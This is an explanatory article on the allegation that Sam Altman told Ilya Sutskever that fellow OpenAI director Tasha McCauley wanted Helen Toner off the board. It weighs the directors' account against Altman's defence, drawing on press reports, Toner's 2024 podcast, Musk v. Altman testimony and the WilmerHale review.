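# The Allegation That Sam Altman Misreported One OpenAI Director's Views to Another

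## The OpenAI board in 2023 and the attempt to remove Helen Toner

People familiar with the thinking of OpenAI's former directors allege that in autumn 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told one director that another, Tasha McCauley, thought Helen Toner should leave the board. They say McCauley had not said this. OpenAI replied that Altman remembered the conversations differently.

The board of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, supervised Altman and could replace him. At the time, he was trying to remove Toner from the board. It had only six members, who had failed for months to agree on new ones, so a single vote could decide who ran the company. On 17 November 2023, four of the six dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and the two sides still disagree about what he told his colleagues about McCauley (the disputed statement) and how much it contributed to his dismissal.

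### A nonprofit board in charge of a company

Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk, the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever and others, as a nonprofit that would build artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity. Private donations soon fell short of the cost of computing. After Musk left in 2018, the remaining founders set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, controlled by the nonprofit's board. According to The New York Times' *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* (2023), the company stated on its website that each director owed a duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

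This left the directors unusually free. In most companies the shareholders elect the board, and a large investor often holds a seat on it. Fortune (2023) reported in the days after the dismissal that Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no board seat. Karen Brenner, who directs law and business initiatives at New York University's business school, told the magazine that OpenAI's board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

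Those decisions included choosing who ran the company. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed with California's attorney general, contains the bylaws it adopted in January 2016. They let a majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum remove any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), an item in an e-commerce newsletter, summarises the analysis of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as an expert for Musk in a later lawsuit. According to that summary, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, and dismissal has since required two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

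### Six directors and three empty seats

In autumn 2023 three of the six directors worked for OpenAI. Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Toner, who had joined the board in 2021. Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. OpenAI did not pay its directors for serving on the board.

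Three directors left the board in 2023, and nobody replaced them: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Two people familiar with the board's deliberations told The New York Times that the remaining directors vetted four candidates for one seat and could not agree on any of them. The newspaper reported that the stalemate hardened the divide separating Altman and Brockman from other directors.

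Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives a more pointed account in *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman. According to the summary of that account in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), the directors were deadlocked for a year over adding an AI safety expert, and Altman and Brockman blocked candidates.

The board's size is probably part of the explanation. Electing a director also took a majority, so on a board of six either half could block the other's choice. A seventh member would have broken every later tie, so it mattered which side each candidate would take. The departures had also reduced the number of votes needed to remove a chief executive from five on a board of nine to four on a board of six, so the four directors who dismissed Altman in November would have been one vote short at the start of the year.

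### Toner's paper and Altman's complaint

In October 2023 CSET, the Georgetown centre where Toner worked, published a policy paper she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. *Decoding Intentions* examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI, and how others can tell. Its main idea is the costly signal, which the executive summary defines as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to deliver. Such commitments are better evidence of intent than statements that are easy to abandon.

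The summary sorts such signals into four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test AI models.
- Sunk costs come priced in from the start, for example when a government or company builds large testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with a promise of sustained verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time. Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily is one of the examples.

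Three case studies apply the scheme. They cover military AI, government efforts to promote AI that respects democratic values, and private companies' release of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The executive summary does not mention OpenAI or its rival Anthropic. Both appear in the case study on private companies, which presents each as an example of a laboratory going beyond public statements.

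For OpenAI, the example in Toner's paper is the "system card" published with GPT-4, which set out the model's risks. According to the paper, researchers received the card well, but it seems to have worked less well as a broader signal of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. It ran on an older model already in wide use, and the paper suggests this is presumably why the company saw no need for equally detailed safety testing. Competitors then hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through internal review. The paper likens the result to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. It adds that the company had drawn criticism over copyright, the working conditions of data annotators and how easily users could get around its products'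 safety controls.

Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another firm had released something comparable, and Toner's paper credits it with avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off. In the paper's terms, the revenue that Anthropic might otherwise have earned was an installment cost, and giving it up made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

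The comparison is unfavourable to OpenAI, but it concerns what outsiders could infer about each company's intentions from its conduct, not which company's models were safer. A chief executive could still object that a member of his own board had put her name to the passage.

A few weeks before his dismissal, Altman met Toner to discuss the paper and then described the meeting in an email to colleagues, which The New York Times saw. He wrote that he had reprimanded Toner, that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and that it was dangerous to the company. He thought the timing made matters worse because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, was investigating OpenAI over the data it used to build its technology. He told his colleagues that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all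 this" and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

In a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), one person said Altman feared that regulatory investigators would read a director's criticism as a sign of deeper trouble inside OpenAI.

Praise for Anthropic may also have revived an older grievance. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021, and three people told The New York Times that the researchers had first asked the board to remove Altman. Anthropic denies that its founders tried to oust him.

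Toner defended the paper as academic work on how the public can understand the intentions of countries and companies developing AI. According to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources, she also wrote to the rest of the board to point out the paper and offer to answer questions about it. If so, the other directors had her account of the paper as well as Altman's.

The evidence for this part is fairly good, since Altman's own email records his complaint and Toner has never hidden her authorship. The evidence for what he then told individual directors is weaker. The passages of the email that the newspaper quoted concern Toner and her paper and do not mention McCauley. The disputed statement comes from later conversations in which, according to Bloomberg's sources, Altman suggested to directors that the others agreed Toner should resign.

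### How the votes stood

Under the 2016 bylaws, every director is a "member" of the nonprofit, roughly like a shareholder in an ordinary company, and only members can remove a director. They do not need a reason. Each member has one vote, and a majority of those present decides, provided that more than half of the directors attend. A removal can also take effect without a meeting, once a majority of all members have signed a written consent.

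With six directors taking part, either route required four votes. Nothing in the bylaws stops a director from voting on her own removal.

OpenAI may have changed these rules before 2023. The 2016 text allows no more than seven directors, but nine sat on the board at the start of 2023, so the nonprofit had presumably amended at least that clause. The majority rule seems to have survived, since *Non-profit motives*, a news analysis from November 2023, says the directors could add or remove board members if a majority agreed.

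Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three votes, but it is partly an inference that they would have voted together. Brockman's support is easy to assume because he quit in solidarity when the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever's position is less clear. He took part in discussions among OpenAI's leaders about whether Toner should go, but he was also at odds with Altman and Brockman that autumn, and Bloomberg reported that the company had reduced his responsibilities in October.

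Even with Sutskever's support, Altman was one vote short of the four he needed to remove Toner. She would almost certainly not have voted for her own removal, so the fourth vote had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley.

McCauley's opinion could matter here, and a mere report of it could matter almost as much. If D'Angelo heard that McCauley wanted Toner gone, he could count four votes without his own and might see little point in holding out. If Sutskever heard the same thing, he would have reason to think that his vote would complete a majority rather than produce a tie. These are inferences from the rules. The press accounts of 2023 describe private conversations, not a formal motion, and do not indicate how D'Angelo would have voted.

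Altman may not have needed a vote. A director can resign at any time, and one who believes that most of her colleagues want her gone has a strong reason to do so. The written-consent rule also allowed a removal without a meeting at which Toner and McCauley could both speak, because whoever wanted it could collect signatures from one director at a time. There is no evidence that Altman planned to do this, but under such rules each director depended heavily on accurate reports of what the others thought.

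Toner's departure would have left five directors, making three votes a majority. The table compares the board with and without her, assuming that Brockman sided with Altman and that the independent directors voted together, neither of which was certain.

| Board | Votes needed | Sutskever votes with Altman and Brockman | Sutskever votes with the independent directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors, including Toner | 4 | 3–3, no majority | 4–2 against Altman |
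| Five directors, without Toner | 3 | 3–2 for Altman | 3–2 against Altman |

So removing Toner would have turned a deadlock into a majority for Altman, as long as Sutskever stayed with him. That majority could have chosen who filled the empty seats. Under the 2016 bylaws, it could also have removed McCauley and D'Angelo without giving a reason.

Within days of the dismissal, the pseudonymous writer Gwern emphasized this in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) posted on his blog. Gwern argued that Toner's paper was a pretext and that Altman wanted a temporary majority so he could appoint friendly directors one after another until he controlled the board permanently. According to Gwern, everyone involved understood this, which was why they had never agreed on replacements.

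The arithmetic depends on Sutskever being a reliable ally, and November showed that he was not. With him on the other side, a board of five could have dismissed Altman as the board of six did. The claim about motive is weaker still, because Gwern was commenting from outside and offered no evidence of what Altman intended. Removing any director from an evenly split board shifts the balance, whether or not the complaint against that director is sincere. Still, the even split gave the independent directors good reason to care how Altman was trying to remove Toner.

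### The dismissal and the evidence about it

On 17 November 2023 Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. On a video call, Sutskever read Altman a statement that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave the public no details. Sutskever then reversed his position and joined nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees in threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive after five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

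Accounts of the preceding weeks vary a good deal in strength. The press reports of November and December 2023 rest largely on anonymous sources. One of them, by Charles Duhigg in The New Yorker, alleged that Altman had played directors off against each other to force Toner out. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* notes that Duhigg cited a source familiar with the events. Toner gave her version publicly, though not under oath, in a May 2024 podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported. Two books followed in 2025, Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, and in April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. The lawsuit Musk v. Altman produced sworn evidence, both from witnesses in court and from depositions, which are recorded testimony given under oath before a trial. An oath makes lying riskier, but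 a director who swears to what a colleague reported about Altman is still giving secondhand evidence.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit purpose for which he had donated money. The complaint at one point contained 26 claims. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v. Altman et al*, Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Neither claim depended on why the board had dismissed Altman, but the subject still came up because, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, testimony repeatedly addressed whether Musk and Altman were trustworthy. Former OpenAI directors criticised Altman's honesty under oath, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*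 (2026). On 18 May the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so it did not rule on whether Altman had been honest with his board.

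## The directors' account: a colleague's view was invented

Keach Hagey has published the fullest version of the episode, in a Wall Street Journal article of 28 March 2025 and in *The Optimist*, the book it came from. Al-Sibai writes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. According to the press reports of 2023, Altman spoke to unnamed directors about McCauley. Hagey identified one of them as Sutskever.

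### What Altman reportedly told Sutskever

After confronting Toner about her paper in October 2023, Altman took his complaint to the other directors one at a time. In December, people familiar with the situation told The Wall Street Journal that he had tried to convince each of them to remove her. An online essay, *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, quotes that report along with reports from The New York Times and The New Yorker.

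The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises Hagey's version of the conversation that caused the trouble. In that version, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of her paper. By this account, he claimed to be reporting McCauley's statement, not giving his own opinion of Toner or guessing how McCauley would vote. Both the summary and the 2023 reports paraphrase Altman rather than quote him.

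Sutskever would have been a receptive listener. In a deposition for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025, reproduced online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified that he had thought it strange for Toner to publish what she did, and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also testified that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave the board, and that he had expressed support for the idea "at least at one point", though he did not remember the specifics. His answers do not establish what Altman said in that discussion, or whether Sutskever formed his opinion of Toner alone or partly because he believed that McCauley shared it.

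When the directors compared notes, some felt that Altman had misrepresented them as supporting Toner's removal, according to The New Yorker. Other directors asked McCauley whether she wanted Toner off the board, and she called this "absolutely false", people with knowledge of the conversations told The New York Times. In Hagey's version, McCauley also answered that she had said no such thing. thezvi notes that Hagey called Altman's remark an egregious lie.

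The directors had reason to talk to one another without Altman. In Al-Sibai's retelling of Hagey's account, Sutskever phoned Toner, which he rarely did, and suggested that she speak to Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati complained to Toner about Altman's management. Sutskever then told Toner about his concerns and spoke secretly to the other independent directors. Toner says that most of the board's conversations with two executives took place in October 2023, and that the attempt to push her out came late that month. If both dates are right, Sutskever was probably already in private contact with the people who could contradict what Altman told him about McCauley. Altman seems not to have known this. Sutskever testified that he kept Altman out of the discussions because he felt Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

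Sutskever also testified that he did not speak to Hagey for the article. Her description of what Altman told him must therefore have come from another source, perhaps directors he had confided in. That would make it secondhand, however many people she interviewed.

### What Toner has said in her own name

Toner said little at first. In a Wall Street Journal interview on 7 December 2023, which Fortune (2023) reported, she declined to discuss specifics and said the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety. The next day, the new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal, and Toner was advised to stay quiet during the investigation.

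Toner gave a fuller account after the WilmerHale review ended, in *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), an episode of The TED AI Show podcast released on 28 May. She said that the press had overplayed her paper and that its substance had nothing to do with Altman's dismissal. She said the problem was that, after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, which "really damaged our ability to trust him".

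Toner did not name Sutskever or McCauley, or repeat what Altman was supposed to have said. Listeners could connect her remark to the disputed statement because newspapers had already described it. She said she could not share every example, but felt free to mention this one because the press had reported it widely. The incident may therefore be well known partly because it was safe to discuss, and it is not necessarily the one that troubled the directors most.

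Toner was a director who took part in the board's deliberations, but Altman did not make the remark to her. She was also its target, and she was not under oath. Still, she put her name to an accusation of lying at a time when, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, everyone else who had described the incident was anonymous.

She said the episode happened when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". Her account is more modest than some retellings, since she did not claim that the episode started those talks. She called it "another example" and attributed the directors' loss of trust to years of similar conduct.

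OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Altman replied in an interview on 29 May, the day after the podcast appeared, saying, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events." Two years later, testifying in Musk v. Altman, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

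Toner has since added little about the incident. In 2025 the podcast host Nathan Labenz asked her about the limits on what she could say. She replied, in Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, that former directors remain bound by confidentiality in a way that former employees are not. She also said there were legal proceedings in which she might have to testify and lawyers could compare her statements for small discrepancies. She called the May 2024 podcast the most detailed interview she had been able to give, and said that what remained was "almost like boring detail", not some worse secret.

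She testified in the spring of 2026. The Verge Today (2026) reported that she described a pattern of deceit, Altman's resistance to the board's oversight and his "manipulation" of its processes. "Manipulation" could include the disputed statement, but it could also refer to many other things.

### Why misreporting a director could disable the board

Toner has publicly explained parts of the directors' reasoning, and sympathetic commentators have supplied others. The argument is strongest when these parts are combined, and it begins with how little a part-time director sees of the company.

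The independent directors had other jobs. Sutskever testified that he had not dealt with Toner or McCauley often in 2023. He saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met, and he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person. Asked how well the two knew the company's operations, he said they seemed to have some familiarity but that he found it hard to judge. Toner told Labenz that directors are generally poor witnesses to a company's culture because they are not immersed in it as employees are.

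Most of what such directors know comes from the chief executive. Toner called Altman the board's "main conduit" and its "main source of information about the company". A board in that position can verify a few of the things it hears and has to take the rest on trust. When it catches the chief executive in a falsehood, it has reason to doubt everything else he has told it. The directors cannot check all of those statements or tell which ones need checking.

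The board did have other sources of information. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI, and the independent directors eventually heard a great deal from Sutskever and Murati. But Toner said that the executives who came forward in October had not felt comfortable sharing their experiences before. If so, the board heard from senior staff only when they decided to take a risk, which directors cannot count on.

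Altman's way of canvassing the directors made such an error hard to catch. In a full meeting, McCauley would have heard him report her opinion. When he spoke to Sutskever alone, McCauley, the only person who could contradict him, was absent, and Sutskever had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Of the six possible pairs among the four directors other than Altman and Brockman, only Sutskever and McCauley could expose the mistake directly, and they seldom spoke to each other.

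Sutskever also would not ordinarily have had much reason to ask his colleague about her view. A director who believes that a colleague has made up her mind does not usually call to confirm it, especially when the question is whether a third colleague should go. The independent directors found the discrepancy in a month when they were already meeting without Altman's knowledge. At a calmer time it might well have gone unnoticed, which was alarming from their point of view because they could not know how many earlier reports of this sort they had missed.

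A false report can also change the opinions it misdescribes. Several directors protect an organisation better than one partly because each judges separately. If Sutskever, already unhappy with Toner's paper, hears that McCauley wants her gone, he may reasonably take that as evidence that his own reaction is sound and become firmer in it. If McCauley then hears, accurately, that Sutskever thinks Toner should leave, she may begin to reconsider. Both would have moved toward removing Toner by relying on each other's judgment, although McCauley never held the view first attributed to her. There is no sign that McCauley's view shifted, but this danger explains why the directors would regard the disputed statement as more than gossip, even though it failed.

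The alleged misreporting was more serious because Altman was trying to change the membership of the board that supervised him. By Sutskever's account, the board's power to dismiss Altman depended in practice on who its members were. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left.

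Altman was also a director, and he was entitled to argue that Toner should go. The independent directors object to how he did it. If he had told Sutskever that the paper was damaging and that Toner ought to resign, Sutskever could have weighed the argument and disagreed. But a statement about what McCauley thought was a report of fact, and Sutskever could only believe it or ask her.

Once someone did ask, the answer required no expertise, because McCauley knew what she had said about Toner. Many disputes between a board and a technology company's chief executive depend on judgment. Toner complained, for example, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman replied that OpenAI had not expected the release to have the effect it did, and reasonable people could disagree about whether such a launch deserved advance notice. Toner said this was the usual difficulty, because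 Altman could produce an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single case. He had less room for such an explanation of the disputed statement, because the other directors could check it by asking McCauley one question.

But McCauley's answer could settle only what she had said and meant. A chief executive can mistake a colleague's irritation for a wish to see someone gone, and pass it on in good faith. If Altman did that, the directors would still have had reason to worry about relying on private conversations, and they might have insisted that he stop speaking for absent colleagues. Their further conclusion, that they could no longer believe him, holds only if he knew McCauley had not said it.

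Toner said that all four directors who dismissed Altman had decided that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", which she called a "completely unworkable place to be in as a board". thezvi goes further and treats this one incident as sufficient, because a chief executive who lies to directors about other directors to gain control of the board should lose his job "pretty much no matter what". Toner has not made so sweeping a claim, but the reasoning is easy to follow from the directors' position. A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it about a product can question staff, hire outside investigators or demand documents, but its members first have to consult one another and agree. If he misinforms them about one another, he interferes with their means of correcting any other falsehood.

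Toner said that before that autumn the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes to deal with their problems with Altman. These might have required him to announce product launches or report safety reviews in writing, but it is harder to think of a rule that would have covered what he told Sutskever in private about McCauley.

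## The case for Altman: a clumsy effort with a legitimate aim

Altman does not deny that he wanted Toner off the board. He has admitted more than once that he handled the matter badly, and he testified that he was not trying to deceive the directors. Someone who sides with him can accept much of the directors' story without concluding that he meant to deceive them. On this view, he had a fair complaint against Toner, pursued it clumsily and misjudged what another director thought.

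### What Altman has said

The defence appeared in December 2023, in the same New Yorker article as the accusation. In The Decoder's retelling, Altman described his approach as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and regarded the discussions as a "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". He reportedly thought that some directors lacked experience and found their responsibilities intimidating. "Ham-fisted" is a concession, but a vague one, since it could describe a chief executive who pressed his colleagues too hard or one who quoted them carelessly.

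On 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced the outcome of the WilmerHale review, Altman apologised for his treatment of a former director who he believed had been harming the company. "I could have handled that situation with more grace and care," he told reporters, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI*. He evidently meant Toner, and he apologised for his manner without withdrawing his complaint about her. On the same call, O'Brien and Hadero reported for the Associated Press, he complained of "people with an agenda" who leaked information to harm the company and "pit us against each other".

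Altman has been fairly generous about the old board's motives. In a later interview, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #10*, he called its members "genuine in their level of conviction and concern" about artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In April 2026, the month The New Yorker published its long investigation, he acknowledged in a blog post that he had mishandled the situation with the former board. He also wrote that being "conflict-averse" had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI", The Decoder reported.

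Conflict aversion would explain a good deal, since someone who dislikes confrontation may find it easier to say that a colleague wants Toner gone than to argue for her removal himself. But it would explain a convenient falsehood at least as well as an honest mistake. It also fits the events imperfectly, because Altman had, by his own account, reprimanded Toner over the paper.

On 12 May 2026 Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, questioned Altman under oath about his honesty. Molo named four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", as Hairsine (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*.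 The Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) reports that he also conceded having told the occasional lie, which few honest witnesses could deny of themselves.

Altman did not accept that the board had dismissed him for lying, and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The board's stated reason was that he had not been consistently candid. Altman said "I do have doubts that was the full reason", and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. The invitation is weak evidence because the directors had reason to want him back even if they still thought he had misled them. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's executives told the directors the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return.

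None of these statements specifically answers the allegation about McCauley. Altman does not appear to have said publicly what he told Sutskever, whether he mentioned McCauley, or what she had said to him about Toner. Press accounts of the cross-examination do not record Molo asking him about this. The closest thing to a specific reply is still OpenAI's 2023 comment that Altman remembered the conversations differently, which disputed the directors' version without giving another. In May 2024 he said he disagreed with Toner's recollection, but he was responding to an interview that contained several accusations. His sworn denial that he was trying to deceive the board is also broad, although it presumably covers this incident.

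Altman may have said little for legal reasons. Musk sued in 2024, and the Washington Post reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was examining whether OpenAI had misled investors. A lawyer would probably advise a client in that position not to reconstruct private conversations from memory, and Toner has given similar reasons for her own caution. But any detailed defence of the disputed statement is therefore a reconstruction that Altman has not confirmed.

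### Why Altman could object to the paper

Altman could reasonably object to a director comparing OpenAI unfavourably with a competitor in print, whether or not the comparison was accurate. A director shares responsibility for the organisation and knows things about it that outsiders do not, so readers may take her comparison more seriously than a stranger's. He could also reasonably think that Toner should have raised the point inside OpenAI first.

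OpenAI's structure weakens this argument somewhat. Its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors, and a director might think that candour about safety, even in public, was part of the job. But Altman was entitled to his own view of what a director of such an organisation should do. The bylaws let the board remove a director without giving a reason, and speaking to colleagues privately before proposing a removal is not in itself improper.

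The best evidence that the complaint was more than a pretext comes from Sutskever, who was not an ally of Altman's by then. His deposition shows that he also disapproved of the paper, and that he discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point supported it. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned him, he recalled that the paper praised Anthropic but not what it criticized OpenAI for.

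Sutskever's support for removing Toner is puzzling, because he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and her departure would have removed one of the four votes he eventually needed. He may have meant it, perhaps because dismissing Altman still looked remote at the time, or he may have exaggerated his agreement to hide his own plans. His testimony does not date the conversation or establish which explanation is right. Either way, his support helps Altman's case a little, because it means that at least one director had privately given Altman grounds to think his complaint was persuading people.

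Sutskever had financial interests that might have inclined him to help OpenAI. He testified that he still had a financial stake in the company, that its value had risen since he left, and that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But he also testified that he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in his memo, so it is hard to see his answers about Toner as a favour.

In answer to Eddy's questions, Sutskever also described an episode that makes Toner's praise for Anthropic look less academic. On the weekend after the dismissal, he said, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said he was very unhappy about it. He recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive, but he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. The talks ended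 quickly.

A defender of Altman could cite this as a sign that he was right to worry about her sympathies. I would not give it much weight, because it is one man's recollection two years later, and the directors were by then looking for a way to keep the company running. It also happened after the disputed statement, so it cannot have been among Altman's reasons in October.

### How he might have misread McCauley

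A legitimate complaint does not excuse a false statement made in support of it. To clear Altman of dishonesty, his defenders also have to explain how he could have believed the untrue thing he told Sutskever about McCauley.

Altman could plausibly have misunderstood McCauley. She might have said that Toner's paper was unwise or badly timed, and Altman, convinced that it was doing damage, might have taken this as agreement that Toner should go. Or she might have given a conditional answer, such as that she would not stand in the way if everyone else wanted Toner to resign. People easily leave out such conditions when they pass an answer on. This is conjecture, because the published accounts report McCauley's denial but not any conversation in which Altman might have formed his impression.

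Sutskever's support could also explain a mistake. According to Bloomberg's sources, Altman suggested to directors that the others agreed Toner should resign. If he said so to D'Angelo or McCauley after Sutskever had expressed support, the suggestion was exaggerated but had some basis. Someone having several such conversations in a few days could mistakenly attribute one person's view to another.

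However, this defence is weaker for the disputed statement than for the others. In Hagey's version, Altman was telling Sutskever about McCauley's view. Support from one director gave Altman no basis for attributing the same view to her, so the defence still depends on something McCauley herself said or implied.

It also matters whether Altman misread McCauley or deliberately exaggerated her views, since "ham-fisted" could describe either. He may have heard her sound annoyed and sincerely believed she wanted Toner out. Or he may have known she was merely annoyed and reported more than that to win Sutskever over. People gathering votes often do this, which might make it forgivable, but the directors would still have had grounds to say that he had misled them.

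The old board did little to find out which it was. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry and without letting him address their concerns, and Sutskever has called the process rushed. The directors reportedly asked McCauley what she had said, but there is no sign that any of them asked Altman what he thought she had said before they decided to dismiss him. They kept their discussions from him because they expected him to fight, and confronting him over McCauley might have alerted him. But by not asking him, they gave up their best chance of hearing an innocent explanation while memories were fresh.

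This is a fair criticism of the directors, but it becomes a weaker defense of Altman as time passes, since he has had years to give the explanation himself.

### The WilmerHale review

The only formal investigation of the dismissal began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who chaired the new board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, led the committee. They later wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step was to commission an outside review.

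Altman influenced the circumstances in which Taylor and Summers were appointed, but he did not pick them alone. The Mendocino Voice reported his testimony that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

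According to the statement that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews with members of the old board, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, together with others that it identified itself. The published summary gives these findings:

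- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The old board's public announcement that day accurately recounted its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- Worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, its finances or how fast it was developing AI did not drive the decision. Nor did anything the company had told investors, customers or partners.
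- They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or hearing Altman's response.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taylor told reporters the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith. The special committee recommended that the full board endorse rehiring Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said.

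If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo agreed with the others less than four months after voting to dismiss Altman. D'Angelo had taken part in the directors' private discussions and probably knew what they had learned from McCauley. His agreement may be the part of the announcement that helps Altman most. It doesn't clear Altman, though, because D'Angelo could have believed the allegation and still concluded, after nearly the entire staff threatened to leave, that nobody else could run the company.

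The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal is narrower than it sounds, because a board that could dismiss a chief executive without cause would rarely have been obliged to do so. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm's review rips*, a Fortune article (Gerut, 2024), reports that the review both absolved the old board and found that it should not have fired Altman. The published text leaves the decision to the directors' discretion and criticises how they carried it out, but it does not include a finding that they should not have fired him.

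Some of the findings are awkward for Altman. The announcement of 17 November gave his lack of candour as the reason for the dismissal, and WilmerHale judged it an accurate account of the directors' reasons. That judgment does not establish that he misled them, since directors can state their reasons accurately and be wrong about the facts. But it is hard to reconcile with his testimony, two years later, that he doubted candour was the full reason. The list of things that did not cause the dismissal also includes OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not Altman's statements to his own board.

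The summary does not address the disputed statement. It does not name McCauley or Toner, mention Toner's paper or the attempt to remove her, or state whether Altman lied to anyone. Gerut noted at the time that it did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

WilmerHale almost certainly heard the allegation. The lawyers interviewed Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, and newspapers described the incident as the review was starting. In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The firm could therefore have asked Sutskever what Altman had told him, and McCauley what she had said to Altman. The public does not know whether it did or what it concluded.

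The omission is weak evidence either way, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in publishing a finding that cleared Altman of one of the best-known charges against him. The summary is only a few paragraphs long and discusses no individual incident.

Outsiders cannot look up the answer. O'Brien and Hadero wrote that OpenAI "did not release the full report", which implies that there was one. OpenAI's statement says that WilmerHale briefed the special committee several times on its progress and conclusions, and that the committee released a summary of findings. It does not mention a written report. The firm may have delivered its conclusions orally, or OpenAI may have kept a longer document private.

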